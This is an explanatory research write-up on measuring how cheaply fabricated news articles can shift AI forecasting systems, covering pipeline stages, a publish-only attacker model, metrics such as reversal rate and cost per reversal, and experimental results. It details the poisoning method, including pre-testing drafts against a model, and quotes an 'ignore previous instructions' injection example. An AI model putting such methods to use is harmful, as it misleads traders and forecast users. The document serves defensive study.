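# Measuring how cheaply planted content can shift an AI forecast

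## How AI forecasters read the news and where planted content enters

An AI forecaster is a system built on a large language model that answers a question about the future with a probability or a number, usually after searching for news. The questions come from politics, economics, finance and sport, such as whether a government will fall by a given date or whether a share price will rise over the next five days. Researchers call this judgmental forecasting because the forecaster weighs news reports, documents and past experience, whereas statistical forecasting fits a mathematical model to tables of data. Companies sell such forecasts, and some operators use them to bet on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. The price of a contract serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability.

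*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a trial of FutureSearch, a commercial forecasting system. Alexander asked it how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and put the chance at 7%. A human superforecaster, one of the rare people whose forecasts consistently beat the average of a crowd, put it at 5 to 10%. FutureSearch listed 212 sources for this one forecast, and few buyers will check them all.

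The system has to read so much because a language model's knowledge ends with its training data. Anything more recent must come in through search, and anyone who can get a page into the index can add to the news that search covers. A planted article is one that someone publishes to move a forecast. It may be wholly invented or a genuine report with a fact changed. Its effect depends on what happens between publication and the final forecast.

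### One question through the standard pipeline

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) rebuilt a pipeline that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024. Lu and Zhang consider it representative of systems in use, and they ran it with small open models on an archive of 17.4 million news articles. One of their 500 questions was whether Tether, which issues a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, would be insolvent in 2025.

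The language model first writes five search queries, and the system adds the question itself as a sixth. A retriever then searches the archive using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts on similar subjects near one another. It returns the 20 nearest articles among those the crawler collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. Next, the language model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6. The basic version keeps up to ten articles rated at least 4, and a stricter version keeps up to five rated at least 5. The model condenses these into bullet points and reasons from them to a probability five separate times, with some randomness in each attempt. The system reports the median of the five probabilities.

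With nothing planted, the forecaster's final probability on the Tether question was 0.15, and the market price was 0.09. Lu and Zhang then added five invented articles about reserve shortfalls and regulatory findings to the archive, and the same forecaster ended at 0.95. In its written reasoning, it treated the inventions as confirmed developments and set aside the base rate, meaning how often such things happen in general. Tether did not become insolvent. Lu and Zhang chose this case as an illustration, and their average shift was much smaller.

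Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. The clean Tether forecast scores (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225 and the attacked one scores (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster's overall score is the mean over all its questions. A forecaster can't improve its expected score by reporting something other than its true estimate.

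### Two multi-agent designs

The standard pipeline chooses all its search queries before reading any results. Stronger systems search, read, and then search again based on what they found. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested this adaptive search on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public benchmark. The language model scored 0.123 without search, where lower is better. Three preset queries to the weaker of two search providers barely helped (0.122), while adaptive search through the better provider scored 0.114. Adaptive search made a larger difference on questions from prediction markets, with the market price withheld (0.085 against 0.116).

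The AIA Forecaster, built by a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs several agents, each a separate run of a language model that chooses its own searches and produces a probability and a written argument. Their forecasts for the same question can differ widely because one agent misses a key report or uses the wrong base rate. Averaging the forecasts reduces the effect of such errors. Alur and colleagues also tried having a language model read all the forecasts and pick a final figure, but this was less accurate than the plain average because the model gave outliers too much weight. They therefore had a supervisor agent instead identify where the agents disagreed, run further searches to settle those points, and only then make a forecast.

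The last step is a statistical correction called Platt scaling. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 0.5, and the correction moves those probabilities toward 0 or 1. In a simple form, it multiplies the log odds by a constant greater than 1. With a constant of 2, for example, 0.60 becomes 0.69 and 0.40 becomes 0.31.

xAI's entry to ForecastBench has far fewer parts. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the company gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, web search, a search of posts on X and a Python interpreter, generated eight forecasts and averaged them.

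In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested planted articles on copies of these two designs, which they rebuilt from their published descriptions (Stadie also co-wrote the AIA report). In the rebuilt AIA Forecaster, ten agents each run up to six searches and read five passages per search. The supervisor runs up to three more searches, and its forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high. The rebuilt Grok system makes eight independent runs of up to six searches each and reports their arithmetic mean, with no supervisor and no correction. Both copies search frozen archives of roughly 3,000 to 4,500 news passages instead of the web. The searches found the planted article in about nine runs out of ten, but it probably faced less competition in such small archives than it would on the live web.

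The newest figures put the best AI forecasters about level with the best human ones. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats.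 Market prices are harder to beat. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price supplied with each question and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose chatbots are about six months behind specialised forecasters, so planted articles are unlikely to remain a problem only for a few specialised services.

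### An attacker who can only publish

When forecasts are good enough to act on, some people have a reason to shift them, such as someone who holds a position in a related market. Zhang and Stadie describe the weakest attacker who could try. The attacker knows the question and which way they want the forecast to move, and can publish content. They have no access to the model, its prompts or the retriever, cannot see the search queries, get no feedback, and do not know which system will answer.

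Lu and Zhang's attacker is nearly the same as Zhang and Stadie's. It might publish on its own domains, content farms, sites that imitate wire services, or platforms that host users' posts. In both studies, the planted text must pass as ordinary news. Lu and Zhang rule out any mention of the forecasting question or a market. Zhang and Stadie rule out instructions to the model and any forecast in the article's own voice, so the system has to draw the conclusion itself.

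Planted content has also fooled people with no AI involved. Zhang and Stadie cite a fraudulent 2021 press release that announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. It went out over a commercial newswire, and Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

Planting false news differs from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a web page. The command might be to ignore previous instructions and send money, and a model that reads the page may carry it out. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference with two imaginary pages that sell airline tickets. One contains a command to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other contains a false promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. A defence that scans for commands can catch the first but not the second, which contains no command. False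 claims can also read just like true ones. Schlichtkrull concludes that an agent has to check such claims against outside evidence and consider how far it can trust the source.

PoisonedRAG, an attack on question-answering systems, and many of its successors insert passages tuned to a target query. Zhang and Stadie point out that these attacks assume access to the retriever or its embedding model. Success rates achieved with such tuning and access are a poor guide to what an ordinary article can do. An attack on a question-answering system also typically has to produce one particular wrong answer, while Lu and Zhang argue that a market manipulator already gains from shifting a forecast by 0.2.

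### Where a planted article can fail

A planted article can drop out at several stages before it affects the reported forecast. The first is indexing, in which a crawler or news feed must collect the page before the forecast date. Zhang and Stadie observe that commercial search indices carry paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and low-reputation outlets alongside major publishers, so a planted article could plausibly be indexed. Neither their study nor Lu and Zhang's tested this, because both put the articles straight into an archive. Zhang and Stadie declined to run a live test because it would have meant planting false financial news on the open web. The results of both studies therefore apply to articles that are already indexed, and exclude any cost of getting them indexed.

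At the retrieval stage, the article has to rank among the few passages that a query returns. The attacker cannot see the queries but knows the question they derive from. Systems that search more give the article more chances, since it only has to be retrieved once. For example, ten AIA agents with six searches each and a supervisor with three can make 63 queries on one question.

The relevance filter favoured the attacker in Lu and Zhang's pipeline, where planted articles averaged 5.8 on the six-point relevance scale and genuine ones averaged 3.4. The planted articles scored higher because they were about exactly the subject of the question, and the filter does not check whether an article is true.

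The planted article must then affect the forecast despite everything else the model reads. It is one of five passages in Zhang and Stadie's single-search systems, and one of about 22 inside a single agent of their AIA copy.

Aggregation determines how much of the movement in individual forecasts reaches the user. In the standard pipeline, all five forecasts start from the same summaries, so a planted article that gets into the summaries can affect every forecast, and taking the median gives little protection. When runs search independently, the article may reach only some of them. If it reaches one of eight Grok runs and moves that run from 0.15 to 0.95 while the others stay at 0.15, the mean rises to 0.25. The median would stay at 0.15 until four runs had moved. When an attacker is pushing a forecast up, Platt scaling pulls the combined forecast back down if it is below 0.5 and pushes it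 further up if it is above 0.5.

A measurement should report how many planted articles, how prominently placed and at what cost, shift a given forecaster's answer by a given amount. Lu and Zhang found no earlier attack study that had counted the documents needed. A single success rate is not enough, because very different systems can have the same one. If one forecaster finds the planted article in 20% of runs and follows it in 80% of those, and another finds it in 80% of runs and follows it in 20% of those, both change their answers in 16% of runs. Getting the article in front of the model more often could raise that rate as much as fivefold, to 80%, for the first forecaster, but by no more than a quarter, to 20%, for the second.

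## How to define a shift, a success and a cost

Measuring a manipulation takes two forecasts from the same system on the same question: a clean one, *p*₀, and an attacked one, *p*₁. The simplest measure is the directional shift, which Lu and Zhang define as

shift = *d* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

where *d* is +1 if the attacker wants a higher probability and −1 if the attacker wants a lower one. A positive shift is a move the attacker's way. On the Tether question the forecast went from 0.15 to 0.95, a shift of 0.80.

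### Probability points and log-odds

Equal shifts in probability can reflect very unequal effects on the forecaster. A forecast that rises from 0.50 to 0.60 goes from even odds to odds of 3 to 2. A forecast that rises from 0.02 to 0.12 goes from odds of 1 to 49 to odds of about 1 to 7, a nearly sevenfold increase. Taking the logarithm of the odds brings out the difference:

log-odds shift = *d* × [ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))]

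| Forecast moves | Shift in probability | Odds multiplied by | Log-odds shift | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1.8 |
| 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.10 | 6.7 | 1.90 | 8.2 |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.42 | 1.8 |
| 0.15 to 0.95 (Tether) | 0.80 | 108 | 4.68 | 20.3 |

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured the same quantity in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, where they showed language models the results of biology experiments one at a time. They call it the weight of evidence and give it in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. For a forecaster that follows Bayes' rule, that factor is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event won't. The factor does not depend on the forecaster's prior probability, so it indicates how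 much weight the model gave a planted article.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) derives how far a claim should move a reader who knows how reliable its source is. On a yes/no question, the reader's log-odds should shift by ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)), where *r* is the probability that the source is right. By that standard, a log-odds shift of 4.68 is the proper response to a source that is right about 99% of the time. The Tether forecaster shifted by about that much in response to five invented articles taken together.

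Probability points still matter to anyone who trades on a forecast. If a market price followed the forecast, the holder of 1,000 contracts that each pay $1 would gain $100 from either of the 10-point moves in the table. Either move would also raise the expected Brier score by 0.01, the square of the shift, if the clean forecast was the true probability. Both units are therefore worth reporting.

Log-odds become unreliable near 0 and 1. They are infinite at the endpoints, so researchers have to cap extreme forecasts, for example at 0.01 and 0.99, and state the cap. Rounding also matters more near the endpoints. Igoe and colleagues found that models that write out their probabilities use fewer than 100 distinct values. A step from 0.01 to 0.02 shifts the log-odds by 0.70, more than a move from 0.50 to 0.60 does.

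A forecast already at 0% or 100% may also have no room to move. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how far one added sentence changes a language model's probability, and noted that a model at 100% cannot go higher when given further support. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of 0% and 100% answers in all 15 model configurations, by 7 to 39 percentage points. It also made the probabilities move less in some configurations. A tester can therefore compare two forecasters only if the tester asks both for their probabilities in the same way.

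The change in Brier score is a poor measure of manipulation because it depends on how the question resolves. Tether stayed solvent, so the attack worsened the forecaster's score by 0.88. If Tether had failed, the same articles would have improved the score by 0.72, from 0.7225 to 0.0025. In Lu and Zhang's results, where only 15% of questions resolved YES, planting articles that argued for NO improved one forecaster's mean Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217.

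### When a shift counts as a success

The reversal rate, as Zhang and Stadie define it, is a conditional probability:

reversal rate = P(attacked forecast is on the attacker's side | clean forecast was on the other side)

On a yes/no question, a forecast's side depends on whether it is above or below 0.5. On a stock question, the forecast is a percentage return, and its side depends on whether the return is positive or negative. Zhang and Stadie also report how often forecasts already on the attacker's side stay there. They call this rate amplification, although it includes forecasts that weaken, such as one that falls from 0.90 to 0.55 when the attacker is pushing towards yes.

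A threshold at 0.5 makes the result easy to state but ignores how far the forecast moved. A forecast that goes from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a reversal, while one that goes from 0.05 to 0.45 does not, though it moved 20 times as far. A study that reports a reversal rate should therefore also report the average shift.

Reversal is also undefined for a neutral article, because no attacker is trying to push the forecast in a particular direction. For those comparisons Zhang and Stadie use the decision flip, the share of runs in which the decision based on the forecast differs from the decision in the clean run. On stock questions the possible decisions are up, down and no call, which means the predicted move is too small to act on. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines attack success against a trading agent in much the same way, as any change in the agent's choice to buy, sell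 or hold. An agent that buys instead of holding counts as a success even if the planted text gave it reasons to sell, so this success rate cannot be compared with a reversal rate across systems.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

Language models answer with some randomness, so forecasts change between runs even without planted content. When Lu and Zhang reran a clean forecaster, its probabilities changed by 0.06 on average and 12% of the forecasts crossed 0.5. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports five reruns of a newer forecasting agent on 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation across runs was below 0.10 on 94–96% of the questions.

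A forecast with a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs is fairly stable, but one pair of runs is not enough to judge a single question. The difference between one clean and one attacked forecast then has a standard deviation of 0.14. Averaging eight clean and eight attacked runs reduces the 95% margin of error for that difference to about 0.10.

If the attacker's direction was fixed beforehand, random changes go both ways and mostly cancel out in an average shift. They don't cancel out in a reversal rate, which starts with the forecasts on one side and counts only crossings to the other, so some reversals can appear even without planted content. Similarly, many forecasts that already agree with the attacker would stay on that side without it. In Zhang and Stadie's stock tests, 83% of these forecasts did so in a clean rerun, compared with 92% when the same type of system saw the planted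 article, so the article accounts for roughly 9 points.

Adding any new document may move a forecast, whether or not its content is false. A placebo article measures that effect:

net effect = effect with planted articles − effect with placebo articles

The placebo run already includes random changes, so subtracting the noise floor as well would count them twice. The placebo run also accounts for displacement, because a placebo article can push genuine articles out of a limited reading list just as a planted article can.

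In Lu and Zhang's tests, five supposedly neutral placebo articles raised the average forecast by 0.036. Planted articles produced a raw shift of 0.215 towards YES but only 0.097 towards NO. After correcting for the placebo's effect, the shifts are closer, at 0.179 and 0.133. Another option is Jhang's method, which pairs each sentence that strengthens a hypothesis with one that weakens it and averages the two signed changes. This cancels the starting probability. It also cancels any constant upward push, which is why Lu and Zhang's shifts average 0.156 both before and after the placebo correction.

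A neutral placebo article is hard to write. The one that Lu and Zhang print for the question of whether Tether will become insolvent reports subpoenas from two regulators and a past shortfall of nearly $1 billion in reserves, so it leans towards YES. If their other placebos lean the same way, subtracting their effect understates the attack towards YES and overstates it towards NO. Zhang and Stadie instead used a genuine article from the same period that the system had not retrieved. Such an article may hold information that ought to move the forecast, so their comparison measures how much more an invented article moves it than ordinary news does, rather than the invented article's effect relative to an empty document.

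### Exposure and the end-to-end rate

Exposure is the share of runs in which a planted article reaches the text the model forecasts from. Retrieval survival is the share of planted articles that the system retrieves and keeps after filtering. If an attacker plants five articles and one of them ends up among the ten documents the model reads, the run counts as exposed, retrieval survival is 20%, and planted articles make up 10% of the documents. Liu and colleagues instead use "exposure" to mean the planted share of retrieved items. One method they tested reached 73% on that measure but changed only 15% of the agent's decisions.

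In an own-retrieval test, some forecasts reverse because the model read the planted article and others reverse by chance. With *e* for exposure, *r* for the reversal rate when exposed and *f* for the floor, meaning the reversal rate when not exposed, the end-to-end reversal rate is

*R* = *e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Zhang and Stadie's hybrid retriever, which combines keyword matching with embeddings, found the planted article in 15% of runs on stock questions. When it did, 76% of opposing forecasts reversed, and when it did not, 20% reversed anyway. These figures give

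0.15 × 0.76 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.114 + 0.170 = 0.284

or about 28%. Most of that is the floor. Subtracting *f* from both sides leaves the part that the attack caused:

*R* − *f* = *e* × (*r* − *f*) = 0.15 × 0.56 = 0.084

The attacker's article caused about 8 reversals in every 100 opposing forecasts, so treating the 28% as the effect of the attack would overstate it more than threefold.

The formula can also predict an own-retrieval result from a forced-context test, if the model follows an article it has found about as often as one placed in front of it. We can check this against Zhang and Stadie's prediction-market results, with a floor of about 5%. For the hybrid retriever, the formula predicts reversal rates of 15% on sports questions, 32% on politics and 27% on economic releases. Zhang and Stadie measured 16%, 31% and 30%.

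The prediction is far too high for their copy of the Grok system on stock questions. Its searches found the article in 90% of runs, and it reversed 93% of opposing forecasts when the article was placed in its context, which implies an end-to-end rate of at least 84%. The measured rate was 41%. A likely reason is that the system counts as exposed if any one of its eight internal forecasts retrieved the article, whereas the forced-context test gave the article to all eight. Testers of multi-agent systems need to record how many agents read the planted text.

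Combining different types of question can also mislead. On questions about whether a price would pass a given level, the article reversed 88% of opposing forecasts when it was in the AI's input, but the retriever found it only 5% of the time because many genuine price reports ranked above it. Multiplying average exposure by the average reversal rate ignores how both vary by question type, so it is safer to apply the formula to each type and average the results.

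### From a number of articles to a cost

A cost curve plots the net shift, or the reversal rate, against the number of planted articles *k* or the money spent. For a target shift *t*, the quantity of interest is the smallest number of articles that achieves it:

*k*\*(*t*) = the smallest *k* for which shift(*k*) ≥ *t*

Random variation makes it harder to tell how many articles are needed to reach a target. In one of Zhang and Stadie's tests, reversal rates were 28%, 37%, 29% and 29% with one, two, four and eight articles. Two articles would appear to be enough to reach a target of 35%, although eight failed to reach it. One remedy is to require that the reversal rate also stays above the target at every larger number tested.

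On some questions, the forecast never reaches the target within the range tested, and leaving those questions out understates how many articles an attack needs. Suppose that in a study of nine questions, four forecasts reach the target, after one, one, two and three articles, and the other five still fall short after ten. The median is 1.5 articles for the four successes but more than ten for all nine questions. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) handles the same problem in tests of harmful requests to AI agents by using survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times. In this method, an attempt that has not succeeded by the limit still counts as evidence about how long success takes.

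*TRACE* (2026), which studies attacks that get chatbots to break their safety rules, calculates the cost per success by dividing the average effort per attempt by the success rate. If *c* is the price of writing and placing one article, this method gives *c* / 0.284, or about 3.5*c*, per reversal for the hybrid retriever. But most of those reversals would have happened without the article. Counting only the extra reversals gives *c* / 0.084, or about 12*c*, for each one.

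Crawlers may also miss an article or collect it too late. Let *q* be the probability that an article is indexed before the forecast date. For a single article,

expected cost per extra reversal = *c* / [*q* × *e* × (*r* − *f*)]

where *e* is now the exposure of an article that has been indexed. If *q* is 0.5, the cost in the example doubles to about 24*c*. For *k* articles, of which a random number *M* get indexed in time, the general form is

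expected cost per extra reversal = *C*(*k*) / (E[*R*(*M*)] − *R*(0))

Here *C*(*k*) is the total spent, including fixed expenses such as setting up a website, *R*(*M*) is the reversal rate with *M* indexed articles, and E is the average over the possible values of *M*. *R*(0) is the rate with nothing planted.

On average, indexing simply scales up the number of articles an attacker must publish, as Lu and Zhang suggest, but an attacker who publishes only that many may still get none indexed. If *q* is 0.5 and articles are indexed independently, publishing two gets one indexed on average, but a quarter of the time neither is. It takes five to have a 95% chance that at least one is indexed. Articles on the same website will often be indexed or missed together, so publishing more of them there helps much less.

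All these formulas count only questions on which the clean forecast went against the attacker's preferred answer. An attacker who cannot see the clean forecast will also spend money on questions where it already matched the preferred answer.

### Medians, worst cases and error bars

An average shift can come from many small movements or a few large ones. In one of Lu and Zhang's tests, the shift was 0.26 on questions where a planted article ranked first in the search results and about zero where the search returned no planted articles. The median describes the shift on a typical question. But an attacker may be able to choose the question and will prefer one whose forecast moves easily, so the upper end of the distribution matters as well.

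The largest shift is a poor estimate of that upper end because the largest of many noisy numbers is partly luck. Suppose the random variation is normal, with a standard deviation of 0.10 per run. Among 500 questions with one clean and one attacked run each, the largest apparent shift would be about 0.43 even if the articles had no effect. After picking out the most vulnerable questions, the tester therefore needs to measure their shifts again with fresh runs.

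Choosing the best of several attacks requires the same care. In *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which is about image classifiers, Goodfellow recommends picking the most effective attack for each test item and then averaging. If two attacks succeed on different halves of the items, each scores 50% on its own, but an attacker who could always choose the right one would succeed every time. In Zhang and Stadie's stock tests, the forecaster reversed its answer on 17% of reruns. At that rate, picking the best of five attacks that have no effect could produce an apparent success rate of 61% if the reversals were independent. Picking attacks on one set of runs and scoring them on another removes this error, but the result applies only to an attacker who can test articles against the system before publishing them.

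Error bars have to reflect the number of questions rather than the number of forecasts. One of Zhang and Stadie's reversal rates uses 1,440 forecasts but only 163 questions, because several systems and models answered each question. Forecasts on the same question share a planted article and news, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Zhang and Stadie therefore sample questions at random with replacement, keep every forecast on each sampled question, and recompute the rate many times. This gives a 95% interval of 78% to 86%. Treating the forecasts as independent would give roughly 80% to 84%, about half the width. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, also resample questions, because all the altered prompts for one question share a single clean baseline.

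*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the size of the correction as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the average number of observations per group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations they are worth. Judging by the two interval widths, Zhang and Stadie's 1,440 forecasts are worth about 330.

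The size of the correction varies widely between datasets. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) found that resampling whole groups widened its intervals by 11–27%, while *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found standard errors up to three times the uncorrected ones. Miller also shows that rerunning a model reduces only the random variation within each question, so beyond some point a tester should spend any remaining budget on more questions rather than more runs. Questions about one event, such as different price levels for the same share on the same day, also belong in one group.

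### Why a measured cost is an upper bound

If five planted articles achieve a given shift, an attacker under the same conditions needs at most five, and might need only two if the articles were better. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the same situation in image recognition. Checking every possible alteration of an image is computationally infeasible, so researchers run a particular attack, and the model's accuracy under that attack is an upper bound on its accuracy under the best possible one.

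Zhang and Stadie's results show some room for improvement in their attack. When their articles on stock questions stated the conclusion outright, the share of changed decisions rose by 7.3 points. They also did not optimise the articles against the defences they tested. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing machine-learning defences, recommends designing attacks with full knowledge of the defence, plotting success rates against the attacker's budget, and checking that a larger budget raises the success rate. If it doesn't, the attacker may be using the budget badly, so a flat curve is weak evidence that the system is robust.

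The bound has sampling error, and it holds only for the system, archive and limits tested. Planting the same articles on the live web could cost more than the estimate from an archive experiment, even for a better attacker.

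## Experiments that hand the model a fabricated article

In a forced-context test, the tester puts the planted article directly into the text that the forecaster reads, instead of having the forecaster search for it. The forecaster always sees the article, so the result depends only on how it responds. That response is a rough upper limit on the effect the same article could have if the system had to find it. The test doesn't measure how often a system would find the article or how much it would cost to publish.

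Zhang and Stadie ran forced-context tests on 183 stock questions and 308 prediction-market questions. The stock questions asked for a share's return over one or five days, its return after an economic announcement, or the gap between two shares' returns. The prediction-market questions were yes/no questions about sports, politics and economic releases, taken from ForecastBench, Polymarket and Kalshi. The attacker generally tried to move the forecasts on these yes/no questions away from the outcome the market favoured.

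### One article among five passages

The basic forecaster searches once, reads five passages and makes one forecast. In the attacked run, the planted article came first, followed by the four best-matching genuine passages. Being first probably helped it, because the model was told in its prompt that the passages were listed by relevance. The model was also told that the evidence might be incomplete or unreliable and that it should weigh it critically.

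Language models that were not being tested wrote the articles. One article reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had unexpectedly fined Disney $2.5 billion. Articles for stock questions described an event without giving a price or a forecast. Those for prediction-market questions were allowed to include figures and quotations from invented sources, but not to state the outcome.

Each stock article also had to shift the forecast of a separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in the direction the attacker wanted. This test removed weak articles, so the stock results apply to an attacker who tries out drafts on a model before publishing. For the prediction-market questions, Zhang and Stadie recorded the test result but did not reject articles that failed.

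The planted article reversed 82% of opposing forecasts on stock questions and 74% on prediction-market questions. When the model couldn't see the article, the rates were 17% and 5%. Subtracting these baseline rates leaves about 65 percentage points for stocks and 69 for prediction markets, so stock forecasts are no easier to manipulate than prediction-market forecasts, despite their higher raw rate.

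| Model | Reversal rate, stock questions | Reversal rate, prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | not tested |
| Grok 4.20 | 97% | 74% |
| Floor, without the planted article | 17% | 5% |

The 82% figure pools the first three models in the table, and the 74% figure pools all four that answered the prediction-market questions. Grok 4.20 followed the article far more often than Claude Sonnet 5 on stocks, but on prediction markets it did so about as often as the other models. A ranking of models by how easily they are misled may therefore hold for only one type of question.

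Reversal rates were stable over time, ranging from 80% to 84% across four periods of stock news between February and July 2026, and from 71% to 79% across five periods of general news between April and August. They also varied little among five single-search designs, from 78% to 85%. Even the design that grades every passage and can drop those graded incorrect had a reversal rate of 84%.

The differences between subjects and between single-search and multi-agent systems were larger. In the tests of the rebuilt AIA Forecaster and Grok system, the article appeared at the top of the first search result each agent received.

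| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 80% | 51% | 88% | 83% |
| AIA Forecaster copy | 54% | 31% | 63% | 62% |
| Grok system copy | 93% | 33% | 77% | 69% |

The stock column covers the 100 questions that all three systems answered. Sports forecasts were the hardest to reverse in every system. Perhaps this is because an invented injury may not be enough to make an underdog the favourite, while an invented announcement can nearly settle a political question.

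The AIA copy resisted the fabricated article better than the basic forecaster, which searches only once, mainly because each AIA agent read about 22 passages instead of five. On stock questions, the article changed 60% of the basic forecaster's decisions and 39% of individual AIA agents' decisions. Combining ten agents added little protection, since the article still changed 34% of the system's final decisions.

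That protection depended on the model. When Zhang and Stadie ran the AIA design with Grok 4.20, the reversal rate rose from 54% to 96%. The Grok design's rate fell from 93% to 60% when they replaced Grok 4.20 with the other three models. A forecasting system's resistance score therefore applies only to the model it was tested with, and the system needs a new test if that model changes.

The article reversed forecasts less often at longer horizons. ForecastBench includes questions about the same shares 7 and 30 days ahead. For 37 of these shares, the article reversed 72% of the basic forecaster's opposing forecasts at 7 days and 54% at 30 days. The rate fell from 53% to 38% for the AIA copy and from 95% to 39% for the Grok copy, although the sample is small and the 95% interval for the 39% figure runs from 17% to 61%. One possible explanation is that the article has less influence on 30-day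 forecasts. Another is that those forecasts start farther from zero, so an equal shift reverses fewer of them. Reversal rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, which is another reason to report the average shift.

### A genuine article in the same place

As a placebo, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article at the top of the list on separate sets of 57 stock and 90 prediction-market questions. It changed 22% of stock decisions, while the fabricated articles changed 64%. The median stock forecast moved by 0.2 percentage points with a genuine article and by 1.0 with a fabricated one. On prediction-market questions, the genuine article changed 17% of decisions and the fabricated one 52%.

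Zhang and Stadie conclude that the presence of a new document explains about a third of the effect. That is probably too high, because it includes random changes. About 7% of prediction-market decisions changed even when the forecaster saw no planted article. Subtracting those 7 points lowers the rate from 17% to 10% for the genuine article and from 52% to 45% for the fabricated one, which reduces the share to less than a quarter.

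The control rules out the possibility that any extra document would have the same effect, but it doesn't show that models respond more strongly to false claims than to equally dramatic true ones. A genuine report of a $2.5 billion fine might move the forecast just as far, which would be the correct response.

Models may respond too weakly to ordinary news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared how models and human forecasters revised their forecasts as new information arrived, and found that the models often moved in the right direction but not far enough. This is compatible with the strong response to planted articles, since most real news is incremental and an attacker can invent something decisive.

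### Why the models follow an invented report

To test whether models can tell that the article is invented, Zhang and Stadie showed four models each passage on its own, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated articles but also 46% of the genuine passages. GLM-5.3 Flash was the most selective, flagging 92% of the fabricated articles and 20% of the genuine passages. Claude Sonnet 5 was the least selective, flagging 100% and 68%.

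A flag with this error rate is weak evidence. Suppose that one article in 100 is fabricated. The probability that a flagged article is fabricated is then

(0.01 × 0.98) / (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.46) ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. The absence of a flag is much more informative, because the models failed to flag only 2% of the fabrications. Under the same assumption, an unflagged article has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being fabricated.

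The models did much better when they could compare passages. When told that exactly one of the five was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They can evidently detect some difference between the two kinds of text but lack a reliable threshold for calling a passage fabricated. Part of that difference may be style. A detector of machine-written text placed about a third of the stock articles outside the range of genuine news, so better-written fabrications might be harder to catch. In normal use, nobody tells the forecaster that one of its passages is false.

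Only 4% to 6% of the forecasters' written rationales expressed any doubt that the invented event was real. The forecasters were asked for two or three sentences, so they may have left out some doubts. The event was a stated reason for 95% of the basic forecaster's attacked forecasts, 77% of those by AIA agents and 80% of those by individual Grok runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the tested models, labeled the rationales, and one author spot-checked the labels.

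The supervisor in the AIA copy was better at noticing signs that the report was suspicious. In 29% of attacked runs, it wrote that the event rested on a single wire report or was missing from other coverage. But it was confident enough to override the agents' average in just 10 of 300 runs. Because it overrides the average only when confident, a supervisor that is unsure about a suspicious report keeps an average that the agents have already moved towards that report. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor overrode the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes went towards the planted article. In all 11, the supervisor's own searches had returned the article.

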